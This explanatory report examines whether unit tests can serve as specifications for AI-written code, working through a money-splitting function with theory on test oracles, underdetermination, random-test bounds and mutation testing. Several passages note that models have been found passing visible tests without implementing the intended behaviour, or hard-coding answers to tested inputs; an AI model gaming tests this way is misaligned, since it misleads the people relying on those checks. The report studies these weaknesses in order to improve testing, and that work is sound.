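# Unit tests as implicit specifications for AI-written code

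## What a test suite says about a program

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of other code on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers collect these tests in a test suite and run it after every change to quickly catch changes that break old behaviour. Since each test pairs an input with a required result, the suite also records what the code should do, and on many projects no more exact record exists. Programmers have argued since the early 2000s over whether that record is a specification, meaning a statement of which behaviours a program may show on every input. The argument matters more now that coding agents (language models that edit files and run programs with little supervision) write so much code and use the tests to tell whether they have finished.

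Take a small function, `split(total_cents, weights)`, which divides a sum of money among several people in proportion to their weights. Cents rarely divide evenly. The existing version of `split` works out each person's exact share, rounds it down to a whole cent, and hands out the leftover cents one at a time, starting with whoever lost most in the rounding. A helper function, `_rank_remainders`, puts the people in that order, and ties go to whoever comes first in the list. The underscore at the front of the name is Python's way of marking a function that outside code should leave alone. Five tests make up the suite:

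| Test | What it runs | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | `split(100, [1, 1, 1])` | `[34, 33, 33]` |
| T2 | `split(100, [1, 1])` | `[50, 50]` |
| T3 | `split(0, [1, 2])` | `[0, 0]` |
| T4 | `split(100, [])` | a `ValueError` with the message "no weights" |
| T5 | `split(100, [1, 1, 1])`, with a mock in place of `_rank_remainders` | exactly one call to the mock |

A mock is a stand-in object that records calls. The mock in T5 also passes each call to the real helper, so `split` still works while the test counts the calls.

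### The test and its oracle

Written out in Python, T1 has three parts:

```python
def test_three_equal_weights():
    weights = [1, 1, 1]              # set-up
    result = split(100, weights)     # call
    assert result == [34, 33, 33]    # assertion
```

The set-up prepares the input, which can take many lines if the code needs a database or a logged-in user. The call runs the code. The assertion checks a condition, and the test fails if that condition is false.

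Most of the difficulty is in the assertion. Researchers call whatever decides whether an output is correct the test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The literature review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function correctly returns false for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, but someone has to know that rule to write a useful test. Judging `[34, 33, 33]` also takes knowledge from outside the test. T1 would look the same whether those figures came from a contract with the payees or from a programmer who ran the code once and pasted in the output.

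Barr and colleagues formally define an oracle as a partial function that maps what a tester does and observes to true or false. "Partial" means that it may give no verdict on some runs, as T1 gives none on `split(101, [1, 1, 1])`. They also define a "ground truth", a hypothetical oracle that always gives the right verdict, but concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) goes further and calls the assumption of a single ground truth unreasonable, since one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. With `split`, one accountant might want the odd cent to go to the first payee and another might want it to go to the largest, and both choices are arithmetically correct.

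### Specifications and the passing set

A specification may need to allow more than one acceptable output for the same input. Meyer (2015), in *Theory of Programs*, therefore builds it from a precondition, which is the set of inputs on which the program has to work, and a relation that links each input to all its acceptable outputs. *Programming Without Refining* (2018) gives an example in which the program takes a whole number $s$ and may return any number from $s^2$ to $s^3$. A program that squares its input and one that cubes it both meet this specification, although their outputs differ for every input above 1. A unit test that requires an output of 4 for input 2 would pass the squaring program and fail the cubing one, though both are correct.

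A program is correct, on this view, if it handles every input in the precondition and never returns anything outside the relation. Write $Pre$ for the precondition, $R$ for the relation and $p(x)$ for what program $p$ returns on input $x$. The correct programs are then

$$\mathrm{Correct}(R) = \{\,p : (x, p(x)) \in R \ \text{ for every } x \in Pre\,\}.$$

That is the subset relation from school mathematics, applied to input-output pairs. In *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics*, Meyer and Weber (2025) rebuilt the theory from ordinary set theory without adding axioms, and checked every theorem with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

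A program is allowed to crash or return nonsense on inputs outside its precondition. T4 puts the empty list inside the precondition of `split` by requiring it to respond with a particular error. Without T4, one could read `split` as a function for non-empty lists only.

Now take a test suite $T$. Its passing set is the set of all programs that pass it:

$$\mathrm{Pass}(T) = \{\,p : p \text{ passes every test in } T\,\}.$$

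Ideally, $\mathrm{Pass}(T)$ and $\mathrm{Correct}(R)$ are the same set. They can differ in two ways. A weak test suite accepts some incorrect program, which is then in $\mathrm{Pass}(T)$ but not in $\mathrm{Correct}(R)$. An over-strict test rejects some correct program, which is then in $\mathrm{Correct}(R)$ but not in $\mathrm{Pass}(T)$. This report uses "weak" and "over-strict" because the literature defines the related terms "sound" and "complete" in conflicting ways. Barr and colleagues call an oracle "sound" if everything it accepts is correct and "complete" if it accepts everything correct. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reverses the two terms for specifications, so a sound specification is one that rejects no valid program.

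The five tests for `split` manage both errors at once. To see the weakness, add one line at the top of the function:

```python
weights = [1] * len(weights)
```

This replaces every weight with 1, so the function divides the money equally. It still passes every test, because T1 and T2 use equal weights, T3 divides nothing, T4 has no weights to replace, and T5 only counts calls to the helper. Yet `split(100, [3, 1])` now returns `[50, 50]` instead of the expected `[75, 25]`. The suite never tests proportional division, which is the function's purpose, and this is easy to miss on a quick read.

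T5 is over-strict. If a programmer deletes `_rank_remainders` and sorts the remainders inside `split`, the function still returns the same amounts for every input, but T5 fails. No relation between inputs and outputs could express what T5 checks, because T5 distinguishes between programs whose outputs never differ. (Barr and colleagues would still count it as having an oracle, since they let a tester observe anything measurable, even the heat from a run.) T1 is harder to judge, because the test doesn't show whether the first payee must get the odd cent. T1 is exactly right if the contract promises that cent to the first payee, but over-strict if the payees care only about fairness to the nearest cent, since `[33, 34, 33]` is then as good an answer as `[34, 33, 33]`.

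Adding a test to a suite can only shrink the passing set or leave it unchanged. More tests can therefore fix a weak suite but not an over-strict one, which someone has to fix by loosening or deleting an assertion. Over-strictness always comes from an assertion that requires too much. Weakness may come from an assertion that requires too little, but in `split` it comes from inputs that nobody tested, and the four assertions about results are fine for the inputs they cover. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey of tests that language models write, recommends assessing an oracle by the behaviour it accepts and rejects, as well as by its likeness to an assertion that a developer would have written. Likeness alone is not enough, because a generated T5 would look professional too.

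Over-strict tests are common enough to have spoiled a well-known benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, and a model solves one if its code passes tests taken from the original project. Experts had screened the problems for over-strict tests before the benchmark was released. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required specific implementation details and so failed working solutions. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so any solution without a function of that name failed before any assertion ran. The rate for the whole benchmark must be lower, because these 138 problems were the ones more likely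 to have faulty tests. But 35.5% of 138 is 49 problems, about a tenth of the 500 even if no other problem has this flaw.

### Tests as executable specifications

Treating tests as a specification grew out of test-driven development, in which the programmer writes a failing test, then just enough code to pass it, and then tidies up. In *The Truth about BDD* (2008), Robert C. Martin, writing as Uncle Bob, described the first step as stating the requirements as unit tests. Kent Beck's *Test-Driven Development by Example* (2003) popularised the method. Its first example runs for 17 chapters and adds multiple currencies to an existing project, according to Slashdot's review.

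The phrase "specification by example" occurred to Martin Fowler at a workshop in 2002, and his essay *SpecificationByExample* (2004) spread it. *SpecificationByExample* says that examples cannot be the only way of stating requirements, because they highlight a few points and leave readers to infer the general rule. But customers with no technical training can come up with examples, whereas Fowler often found that writing general conditions for business software was as hard as writing the solution. A test also states what the code does a second time, in a different form, so an error has to be in both to go unnoticed.

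Melnik and Martin went further and held that tests and requirements become indistinguishable as formality increases. LeSS's *Specification by Example*, a guide to large-scale agile development, quotes them with approval.

Bertrand Meyer had voiced the main objection in September 2003, some months before Fowler's essay appeared. "A test checks one case", Meyer told the interviewer Bill Venners in *Contract-Driven Development* (2004), while a contract (a general statement of what a routine expects and guarantees) covers them all. One can derive specific cases from a general statement, but not the reverse. Meyer gave the example of a list that testers had only tried with something in it, until one day it was empty and everything crashed. A blog reply to Fowler and others, *Are Tests really Specifications?* (2006), made a similar complaint using exponentiation. No number of examples such as $2^4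 = 16$ defines it, but two short equations, $a^0 = 1$ and $a^n = a \cdot a^{n-1}$, define it for every whole-number exponent. A reader answered that most developers understand examples far better than written specifications.

Examples work well for people who already partly know the answer. Someone who sees $2^4 = 16$ and the word "power" can recall the equations for exponentiation, and someone who sees a parameter called `weights` will not write a version of `split` that ignores it. In both cases, the name and the reader's general knowledge supply information that is wrongly credited to the tests.

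Fowler also considered the objection that a supplier who had only the tests to satisfy could return hard-coded answers to the specific test inputs. He replied flippantly that anyone with such a supplier has bigger problems, and less flippantly that specification by example works only where both sides are collaborating. The objection looks more serious now, because collaboration is usually a safe assumption with a human colleague but has to be checked empirically for code generators. Researchers have found models that pass visible tests without implementing the intended behaviour.

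### Why it matters now

Code review used to make up for much of what a test suite left out. A colleague who read the added line in `split` would have asked about it, whether or not a test covered it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the human reviewers who remained increasingly approved changes without comment.

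The same study found, reassuringly, that the rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat. Perhaps the reviewers had not been catching much. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and a payout that is wrong only for unequal weights could go unnoticed for a long time. The study also covers only one company, a keen adopter of AI tools with no limit on its spending on them. It does establish that fewer people now look at each change, so the automated checks have to specify more of what people wanted.

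Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and places tests at the low-effort, partial end of a range of ways to close it. Tests can still resolve ambiguity in a request. A model asked to remove duplicates from a list will typically keep one copy of each element, but the user may have wanted to remove every element that appears more than once. A test requiring `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` to become `[1, 3, 4]` rules out the first reading more reliably than another paragraph of English would.

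Some practitioners go much further than Lahiri. In March 2026 the software developer Doug Turnbull argued that tests become the actual source code in AI programming. On this view, agents "compile" programs from the tests, people stop reading the result, and if an agent gets something wrong it is because "We left out a test." Turnbull accepts that a model has defaults for what counts as correct in familiar jobs such as login screens, and that the tests matter when someone cares about a detail. A programming course from Panaversity omits that qualification and calls code that passes the tests "correct by definition". Taken literally, this makes the passing set the specification, so the version of `split` that ignores its weights is a correct program, though hardly anyone who had to pay people with it would agree.

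Tests can in principle be called source code. Meyer's theory draws no absolute line between programs and specifications, since an assignment statement is implementation to an application programmer and specification to the compiler writer. But "compile" is a poor word for generating code from tests, because a compiler has to preserve the behaviour that the source code determines, and a handful of tests leaves most of the behaviour undetermined.

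*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on the website of Imperial College London's computing department, takes the opposite view. It calls the unit tests that current models generally produce "a fragile shield" against AI-generated bugs, because if the developer and the model both forget an edge case, the tests pass and the production code stays broken. Its main remedy is property-based testing, in which the programmer states a rule once and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. Forgotten cases also weaken Fowler's double check, which depends on the two statements being different enough to expose each other's errors. A model that writes both the code and the tests may well leave the same case out of each. The source of the expected values matters too. Jenn Cooper, chief technology officer of the software company Forestwalk, observes in *Link: Test Coverage Won't Save You* (2026) that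 tests verify that code does what it did before, not that this was ever right.

Turnbull and *The Specification Spectrum* both trace the failure to a missing test, but they differ over how likely anyone is to think of that test in time. Neither helps much with T5, where the fault is a test that shouldn't be there. Suppose someone does notice the problem with `split` and adds the obvious sixth test, that `split(100, [3, 1])` must return `[75, 25]`. The version that ignores its weights now fails. But a version that respects the weights and gives all the leftover cents to the first person in the ranking passes all six tests. When six people share a dollar equally, that version pays one of them 20 cents and the others 16.

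## How much a finite set of tests leaves open

Call the existing version of `split` program A. Program B also rounds every share down, but instead of handing out the leftover cents one each, it gives them all to the first person in the list. Both programs pass T1 to T4. The only one of those tests with a leftover cent is T1, where the tie-break sends it to the first person anyway. On `split(101, [1, 1, 1])` there are two leftover cents, and A returns `[34, 34, 33]` while B returns `[35, 33, 33]`. (B fails T5 unless it calls `_rank_remainders` and ignores the answer, which is one more mark against T5.)

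Philosophers of science call this underdetermination: the evidence fits more than one theory. With tests, it is possible to put numbers on it.

### Counting the survivors

A function that takes four bits and returns one bit has 16 possible inputs. It may return 0 or 1 on each, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ such functions. Each test on a new input fixes the output for that input and rules out half of the remaining functions. Ten tests on different inputs therefore leave $2^6 = 64$ functions.

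On each of the six untested inputs, 32 of those 64 functions return 0 and 32 return 1, so the ten passed tests give no reason to expect one answer over the other. Anyone who expects a particular answer is relying on something besides the tests, such as a belief that the function is simple.

These are counts of functions, meaning distinct input-output behaviours. Counting the programs that pass the tests would be no use, because renaming variables or adding comments is enough to produce infinitely many programs for each function.

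Even for a single untested input, `split(101, [1, 1, 1])`, T1 to T4 allow 5,253 results, one for each way to divide 101 cents among three people in whole cents. If each person's amount must also differ from their exact share by less than a cent, only three results remain: `[34, 34, 33]`, `[34, 33, 34]` and `[33, 34, 34]`. This rule takes one sentence of English and applies to every other input too, but the tests don't include it.

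In the 1970s John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart looked for a criterion of test thoroughness that would guarantee that any program passing a thorough test was free of errors. Researchers soon found that no computable criterion meets these requirements, according to Zhu, Hall and May's *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997).

### Test sets that are complete for a class

Tests go much further when there are fewer candidates. Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux (2000), in *Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes*, call a set of test inputs $D$ complete for a class of functions $H$ if any two different functions in $H$ give different results somewhere in $D$:

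$$\text{for all } f, g \in H: \quad f \neq g \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \neq g(x) \ \text{ for some } x \in D.$$

If both the program and the intended function belong to $H$, a program that gives the right outputs on $D$ is right everywhere.

How much a finite test suite settles depends on the class of programs being considered, and it can range from everything to almost nothing. Polynomials are a familiar example. If two polynomials of degree at most $n$ agree at $n+1$ points, their difference also has degree at most $n$ and is zero at those points. A non-zero polynomial of that degree has at most $n$ zeros, so the difference is zero everywhere and the two polynomials are the same. Any $n+1$ points are therefore complete for polynomials of degree at most $n$, but not for all programs, or even for polynomials of degree $n+1$. For example, if the right answer is $x^2$ and the tests use 0, 1 and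 2, then $x^2 + x(x-1)(x-2)$ passes all three but returns 15 instead of 9 for the input 3.

Le Métayer and colleagues extended the idea to small recursive programs, where it can yield proofs. One of their examples is a program that reverses a list. To show that the result always has the same length as the original, they replace each list in the program with its length, which turns the program into a function on whole numbers. A syntactic analysis of how this function calls itself places it in a class for which the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 are a complete test set. Running the real program successfully on four lists, one of each length, then proves the property for lists of every length. The four tests are only a proof if a person or a tool has first read the program and placed it in the class.

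A small class for `split` contains A, B and C, where C is the version from the end of the last section that gives all the leftover cents to the first person in the ranking. A single test, `split(101, [2, 3, 3])`, is complete for this class. Rounding down gives 25, 37 and 37, which leaves two cents over, and the first person listed has lost the least. A returns `[25, 38, 38]`, B returns `[27, 37, 37]` and C returns `[25, 39, 37]`. Finding that input took some thought about how the three programs differ, and a fourth program could still agree with A on it.

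### Inferring the program from its tests

In 1983 Elaine Weyuker proposed judging a test set by how much someone could learn from it. The tests contain enough information to determine the program if an inference procedure that has not seen the code can produce an equivalent program from the test inputs and outputs. *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (Bergadano and Gunetti, 1996) spells out Weyuker's definitions. The tests are "program adequate" if the inferred program is equivalent to the one under test, "specification adequate" if it satisfies the specification, and "inference adequate" if the inferred program, the program under test and the specification all agree. The distinction matters when the code may already be wrong. A very large suite recorded from program B might be program adequate and still describe the wrong rounding rule.

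T1 to T4 fall well short of this standard. A procedure that prefers short programs would probably infer the version that ignores its weights.

Even tests with high coverage (the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute) can leave some of its behaviour open. *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing* (Fraser and Walkinshaw, 2012) gives the example of a function that sorts people into five categories by body mass index. Five tests, one for each category, execute every branch and every path, but they miss a bug that labels people with an index between 21 and 25 as overweight instead of normal. Nobody who saw only the five heights, weights and labels could work out the formula, let alone the thresholds.

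Whether a test set is adequate for a program depends on which other programs could have been written instead. According to Bergadano and Gunetti, Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin distinguished two notions of adequacy in 1982. The first compares the program with a known correct one and requires that agreement on the tests imply agreement on every input. The second needs only a set of alternatives that includes at least one correct program, and the tests must distinguish the program from every alternative that behaves differently. Identifying those alternatives is hard because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent.

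Bergadano and Gunetti devised a procedure that uses alternative programs to generate tests. It starts with an empty test set. At each step it finds an alternative that agrees with the program on all the tests so far, looks for an input on which the two differ, and adds that input to the tests. It stops when every alternative that agrees with the program on the tests is equivalent to it. They proved that this produces an adequate test set if there are finitely many alternatives and an algorithm can decide whether they are equivalent. Where no such algorithm exists, their system searches for a distinguishing input only for a limited time.

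It seems natural that if a learner can infer a program from examples, some finite set of examples must be enough to test it. Cherniavsky and Smith (1987), in *A Recursion Theoretic Approach to Program Testing*, compared the two tasks and found them quite different, according to Bergadano and Gunetti: for many simple classes, learning is easy and yet no adequate finite test set may exist. Take the functions that return 0 on all but finitely many whole numbers. A learner that sees the outputs for 0, 1, 2 and so on can always guess "zero, apart from the exceptions so far". After the last exception this guess is right and stays right, but the learner never knows that no more exceptions are coming. A tester has to stop at some point, and the next exception may lie just beyond it. (Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Beyond Pass/Fail*, a review of testing by inference, report the opposite conclusion,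 that inference is harder than testing. It isn't for this class.)

### How many random tests are enough

Exact identification, as Angluin defined it in 1988, requires the learner's only guess to be exactly right. Leslie Valiant's theory of "probably approximately correct" learning is less strict, allowing a small error rate and a small chance of failure. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains how Valiant's theory connects to testing.

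Let $H$ be a finite class of candidate behaviours that includes the right one. Suppose the $m$ test inputs are independent random draws from the distribution of inputs the program will receive in use. A candidate is bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from that distribution, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error rate.

A bad candidate passes one random test with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$. Because the tests are independent, it passes all $m$ of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad candidates, so the probability that any of them passes everything is at most $|H|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Keeping this below a chosen chance of failure $\delta$ requires

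$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For $2^{100}$ candidates, an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to $(69.3 + 3.0)/0.01$, or about 7,230 tests. With probability at least 95%, every candidate that passes all of them is correct on at least 99% of inputs.

Almost all of the 7,230 tests come from the size of the class. Reducing the chance of failure from 5% to one in a million adds only about 1,080 tests. $2^{100}$ is a small class for software, since a hundred bits is about twelve characters of text. For all programs of 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character, the formula gives about 555,000 tests.

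None of this applies directly to a suite like T1 to T5. The 5% is the chance of an unlucky random draw, and nobody drew those inputs at random. They aren't independent either, since T1 and T2 both divide a dollar equally. The 1% refers to inputs that occur in use, whereas programmers tend to pick small, round ones. Thousands of random tests also need thousands of correct answers. A reference implementation (an existing program taken as the standard of correct behaviour) can supply them if one exists, but working them out by hand is hopeless.

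A well-chosen test can also be far more informative than a random one. Random payouts might never include the empty list in T4, and $n+1$ points determine a polynomial of degree at most $n$. But choosing such tests depends on what the tester already knows about the program or its likely faults, and the formula doesn't account for that knowledge.

The formula covers every member of $H$ at once, so it still holds if the author reads the tests before writing the program, as coding agents do, provided $H$ includes every program the author might write. If the author might store the answers to $m$ yes-or-no tests in a table, $H$ has at least $2^m$ members, and the formula requires at least $0.69\,m/\varepsilon$ tests, which is more than $m$ for any error rate below 69%. Adding tests doesn't help, because the number required grows faster than the number available. The guarantee is therefore only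 available for authors whose programs are much shorter than the list of answers they have seen.

Walkinshaw and colleagues avoid having to choose $H$ by bounding how many random tests it takes before further tests will rarely execute new code. They confirmed their bound on 7,198 Java units. The bound does not cover whether the code's output is correct.

### Assumptions about the author

The tests cannot supply the limit on $H$, so it has to come from a belief about whoever wrote the code. Bernot (1991), in *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, made this explicit:

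$$\text{hypotheses about the program} + \text{success on the tests} \iff \text{correctness}.$$

Stronger hypotheses about a program allow fewer tests. Someone who assumes almost nothing has to test every possible input, while someone who assumes that the program is correct needs no tests, which Bernot calls the "lazy example". Ordinary testing falls between these extremes, and testers usually leave their hypotheses unstated. If the program violates those hypotheses, passing the tests no longer implies that it is correct.

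Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1992), in *A Formal Approach to Software Testing*, name two common kinds of hypothesis. A uniformity hypothesis picks out a group of inputs $D$ on which the program is likely to behave in the same way. In Gaudel (2017) it takes this form, where $\Phi(t)$ means that the program satisfies the requirement on input $t$:

$$\Phi(t_0) \text{ for one } t_0 \in D \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi(t) \text{ for every } t \in D.$$

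Bernot and colleagues use the example of a stack, a pile of values from which a program can remove only the top one. Pushing a value onto a stack and then popping it off should restore the original stack. Testers commonly assume that the particular value makes no difference, so they test only one, such as 3. A regularity hypothesis assumes that if the program is right on every input up to some size $k$, it is right on larger ones too.

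For `split`, a tester could assume uniformity over all lists of equal weights. Program B breaks that assumption, because it is right on `split(100, [1, 1, 1])` and wrong on `split(101, [1, 1, 1])`. The assumption would hold for A, B and C over a narrower group, equal weights with exactly one leftover cent, but covering all the narrow groups takes more tests. Assuming regularity would let a tester stop at, say, four people, but that assumption would fail for a program that stores the shares in a fixed table of eight rows.

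The best-known hypothesis, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that people write programs that are close to correct, so a faulty program is a correct one with a few small mistakes. Its companion, the coupling effect, is that tests which catch the small mistakes also tend to catch combinations of them. Both date from the 1970s and are still in use. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent writes tests while another tries to plant faults that the tests miss, and it cites both hypotheses as the reason for limiting each fault to a single line.

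Tests that catch small artificial faults may be less reliable at catching the faults of language models than those of human programmers. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) had five models write 233,300 Python solutions to benchmark problems, and found 73,785 that behaved differently from the reference implementation. They discarded any that a quarter or more of their tests exposed, then kept the hardest remaining case for each model on each task, which left 6,066. They then assembled test suites that caught as many small artificial faults as a large pool of tests could. On average, these suites exposed only 32.2% of the models' faults. Hamidi and colleagues conclude that artificial faults do not couple with the faults of language models, although earlier work had found that they do couple with human faults.

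This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The selection removed the faults that were easy to expose, which were most of them, so a low rate was likely. Half of the prompts were deliberately defective, for example ambiguous or incomplete, and a model that fills a gap differently from the reference implementation has not necessarily made a mistake. The experiment also did not include a matching set of human faults.

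Still, AI-written faults could plausibly differ. Program B cleanly implements a different rounding rule, with no slip such as `<` in place of `<=`. A competent author might write it after misreading a request or guessing at something the request left out. Hamidi and colleagues cite earlier research that traces many errors in generated code to under-specified or ambiguous prompts. A safer hypothesis for an AI author may be that the code is close to a correct program for some reasonable reading of the request. This hypothesis is weaker than the original because it admits B, so it calls for more tests. Uniformity is even less reliable, because a model that has seen the tests can hard-code their answers, making the program treat a tested input differently from its neighbours.

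### Mutation testing

Testers usually measure what a suite misses by planting faults and counting how many it catches. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate change, and a test "kills" it by giving a different result on the mutant than on the original. Zhu and colleagues define the mutation score as the percentage of mutants killed, excluding those equivalent to the original. In effect, the tester has replaced the vast class $H$ with a short list of slight variants of the program.

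Here is program A in full:

```python
def _rank_remainders(total_cents, weights):
    lost = [total_cents * w % sum(weights) for w in weights]
    return sorted(range(len(weights)), key=lambda i: -lost[i])

def split(total_cents, weights):
    if len(weights) == 0:
        raise ValueError("no weights")
    shares = [total_cents * w // sum(weights) for w in weights]
    leftover = total_cents - sum(shares)
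    for i in _rank_remainders(total_cents, weights)[:leftover]:
        shares[i] += 1
    return shares
```

The table lists seven mutants. Its last column shows what each returns for `split(101, [2, 3, 3])`, where A returns `[25, 38, 38]`.

| Mutant | Change | Killed by T1 to T5? | Result for `split(101, [2, 3, 3])` |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | `== 0` becomes `<= 0` | no | `[25, 38, 38]` |
| M2 | the error message becomes empty | yes, by T4 | `[25, 38, 38]` |
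| M3 | `* w //` becomes `* 1 //` | no | `[13, 13, 13]` |
| M4 | `- sum(shares)` becomes `+ sum(shares)` | yes, by T1 | `[26, 38, 38]` |
| M5 | `+= 1` becomes `-= 1` | yes, by T1 | `[25, 36, 36]` |
| M6 | `+= 1` becomes `+= leftover` | no | `[25, 39, 39]` |
| M7 | `-lost[i]` becomes `lost[i]` | no | `[26, 38, 37]` |

M1 is equivalent to A because a list cannot have negative length. The suite kills three of the other six mutants, so its mutation score is 50%. The three survivors have obvious faults. For example, M3 pays out only 39 of the 101 cents, and M6 pays out 103. Adding a test of `split(101, [2, 3, 3])` kills all three and raises the score to 100%.

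Even then, the suite does not settle who should get the leftover cents. Suppose program D gives them to the people with the largest weights, one each, with ties going to whoever comes first. If D does this by changing the order inside `_rank_remainders`, it passes all five original tests, the extra one, and `split(100, [3, 1])`. But on `split(100, [1, 5])`, A returns `[17, 83]` and D returns `[16, 84]`. D was not on the list of mutants because the list contained only small edits to A, and D uses a different rule for assigning leftover cents.

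The score also depends on which mutants are counted. Someone has to identify the equivalent mutants, and language models make mistakes at this. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) analyses 129 such mistakes and finds that models often judge a statement without considering what the earlier code guarantees about its values. Tools also differ in how they count mutants in code that the tests never execute. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), one score is 26.09% if those mutants count as survivors and 41.38% if they are excluded.

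### How well mutation scores predict missed faults

Mutation scores measure something that coverage misses. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found almost no correlation between mutation score and line coverage ($r = 0.11$), since nearly all the suites had coverage close to 100%. Suites with more test functions tended to have lower mutation scores ($r = -0.31$). But killing artificial faults is only useful if it is associated with catching real ones. Earlier research by Mike Papadakis and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two after controlling for suite size.

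Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, revisited the question for AI-written tests. They used 11 language models, two of them both with and without a reasoning mode, to write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods that had each once contained a real bug. A suite caught a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed method and failed on the buggy one. Across the 13 model settings, average mutation score correlated strongly with the share of bugs caught ($r = 0.86$), and the correlation persisted when every suite had the same number of tests. Among suites by the same model, it was weak. A mutation score can therefore help someone choose a model to write tests, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular suite from that model will miss a bug. Average branch coverage predicted the ranking of models equally well ($r = 0.86$)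 and takes much less computation.

Those figures come from tests that the models wrote when given the fixed code. When AI-written code is new, nobody knows yet whether it has bugs. Mutation testing requires a suite that passes on the current program, which excludes any test that exposes an existing bug, so Zhao and colleagues consider the method inapplicable in that situation. Coverage also had little predictive value there. In one of their examples, a model given a faulty method for comparing text wrote a test that required the faulty answer. Similarly, a suite for `split` recorded from program B could kill every mutant of B without revealing that B has the wrong rounding rule.

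Hamidi and colleagues found that test suites chosen for their mutation score ran inputs that exposed about a third of the faults, but the suites' assertions flagged only 1 to 2%. When a model wrote the assertions from the task description, without seeing the code, detection by these suites rose by nearly seven percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. So the inputs were often good enough but the expected outputs were wrong, which no score based on the existing program can reveal.

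Individual survivors are often more useful than the percentage, because each is a specific program that someone can accept or reject. Language models can now produce more varied survivors than small edits can. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) alters the plain-language description of a program and has a model implement the altered version. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives a model the visible tests and asks for a program that passes them but fails at least one test in a larger hidden suite. Either method could produce program D. The tests would not show whether D is faulty, because that depends on whether anyone promised the payees that the odd cents would go to the largest remainders.

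## Telling laws from implementation detail

Parts of T1 to T5 raise the same doubt as program D. Before generalising from a test, someone has to decide whether each of its requirements is a law, which every correct version of `split` satisfies, or an implementation detail, which a correct version could lack. An assertion tests an implementation detail if a correct program with a different internal structure could fail it.

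Kent Beck listed twelve desirable properties of tests, two of which help separate laws from implementation detail. A test should be "behavioral", meaning its result changes if the code's behaviour changes, and "structure-insensitive", meaning its result stays the same if only the code's structure changes. A developer who blogs as hannomalie quotes the list in *Test Desiderata* and ranks structure-insensitivity among the three most valuable properties, because it lets a team reorganise code and still trust the tests.

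T5 has neither property, since it rejects a harmless reorganisation and passes any program that calls `_rank_remainders` once, whatever that program pays out.

### A criterion

The interface of a piece of code is the set of operations and outputs that its users are entitled to rely on. Write $p \sim_I q$ if nobody could tell programs $p$ and $q$ apart by using the interface $I$, and $a(p)$ for the verdict, pass or fail, that assertion $a$ gives on $p$. The assertion is independent of structure if

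$$p \sim_I q \;\Rightarrow\; a(p) = a(q) \quad \text{for all programs } p \text{ and } q.$$

One pair of programs is enough to show that an assertion is not independent. If the interface of `split` is the list it returns and the type of any error it raises, then Program A and the version with sorting moved inside `split` are indistinguishable through it, but T5 passes one and fails the other. T1 is independent because its result depends only on the returned list.

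The answer can change with the interface. Suppose another team's payslip page calls `_rank_remainders`, with permission, to explain who received the odd cents. The helper is now part of the interface, so an assertion about the ranking it returns is independent of structure. T5 still depends on structure, because the payslip page cannot detect whether `split` calls the helper or does its own sorting.

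Expanding the interface can only make more assertions count as independent, since any two programs that look the same through the larger interface also look the same through the smaller one. If the interface included the source code itself, every assertion would qualify. Someone therefore has to decide what the interface includes before judging the assertions, and they can't just infer it from the tests, because the tests may check details outside it.

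Nor does independence of structure make an assertion a law. T1 is independent, yet it rejects `[33, 34, 33]`, which may be a correct answer. A correct program can fail an assertion because its code is organised differently, or because it behaves differently in a way that the specification allows. The formal criterion detects only the first problem, so a full procedure needs more steps:

1. Write down the interface, using the documentation, any contracts and the people who call the code.
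2. Look for two programs that are indistinguishable through the interface but get different verdicts. If they exist, the assertion enforces an implementation detail.
3. Otherwise, look for a program that behaves differently, fails the assertion and might still be correct. If there is none, the assertion reflects a law. If there is one, the assertion records a convention, and someone who knows the requirements has to decide whether it is compulsory.
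4. If an assertion combines several requirements, split it up and sort the parts separately.

### Where the interface ends

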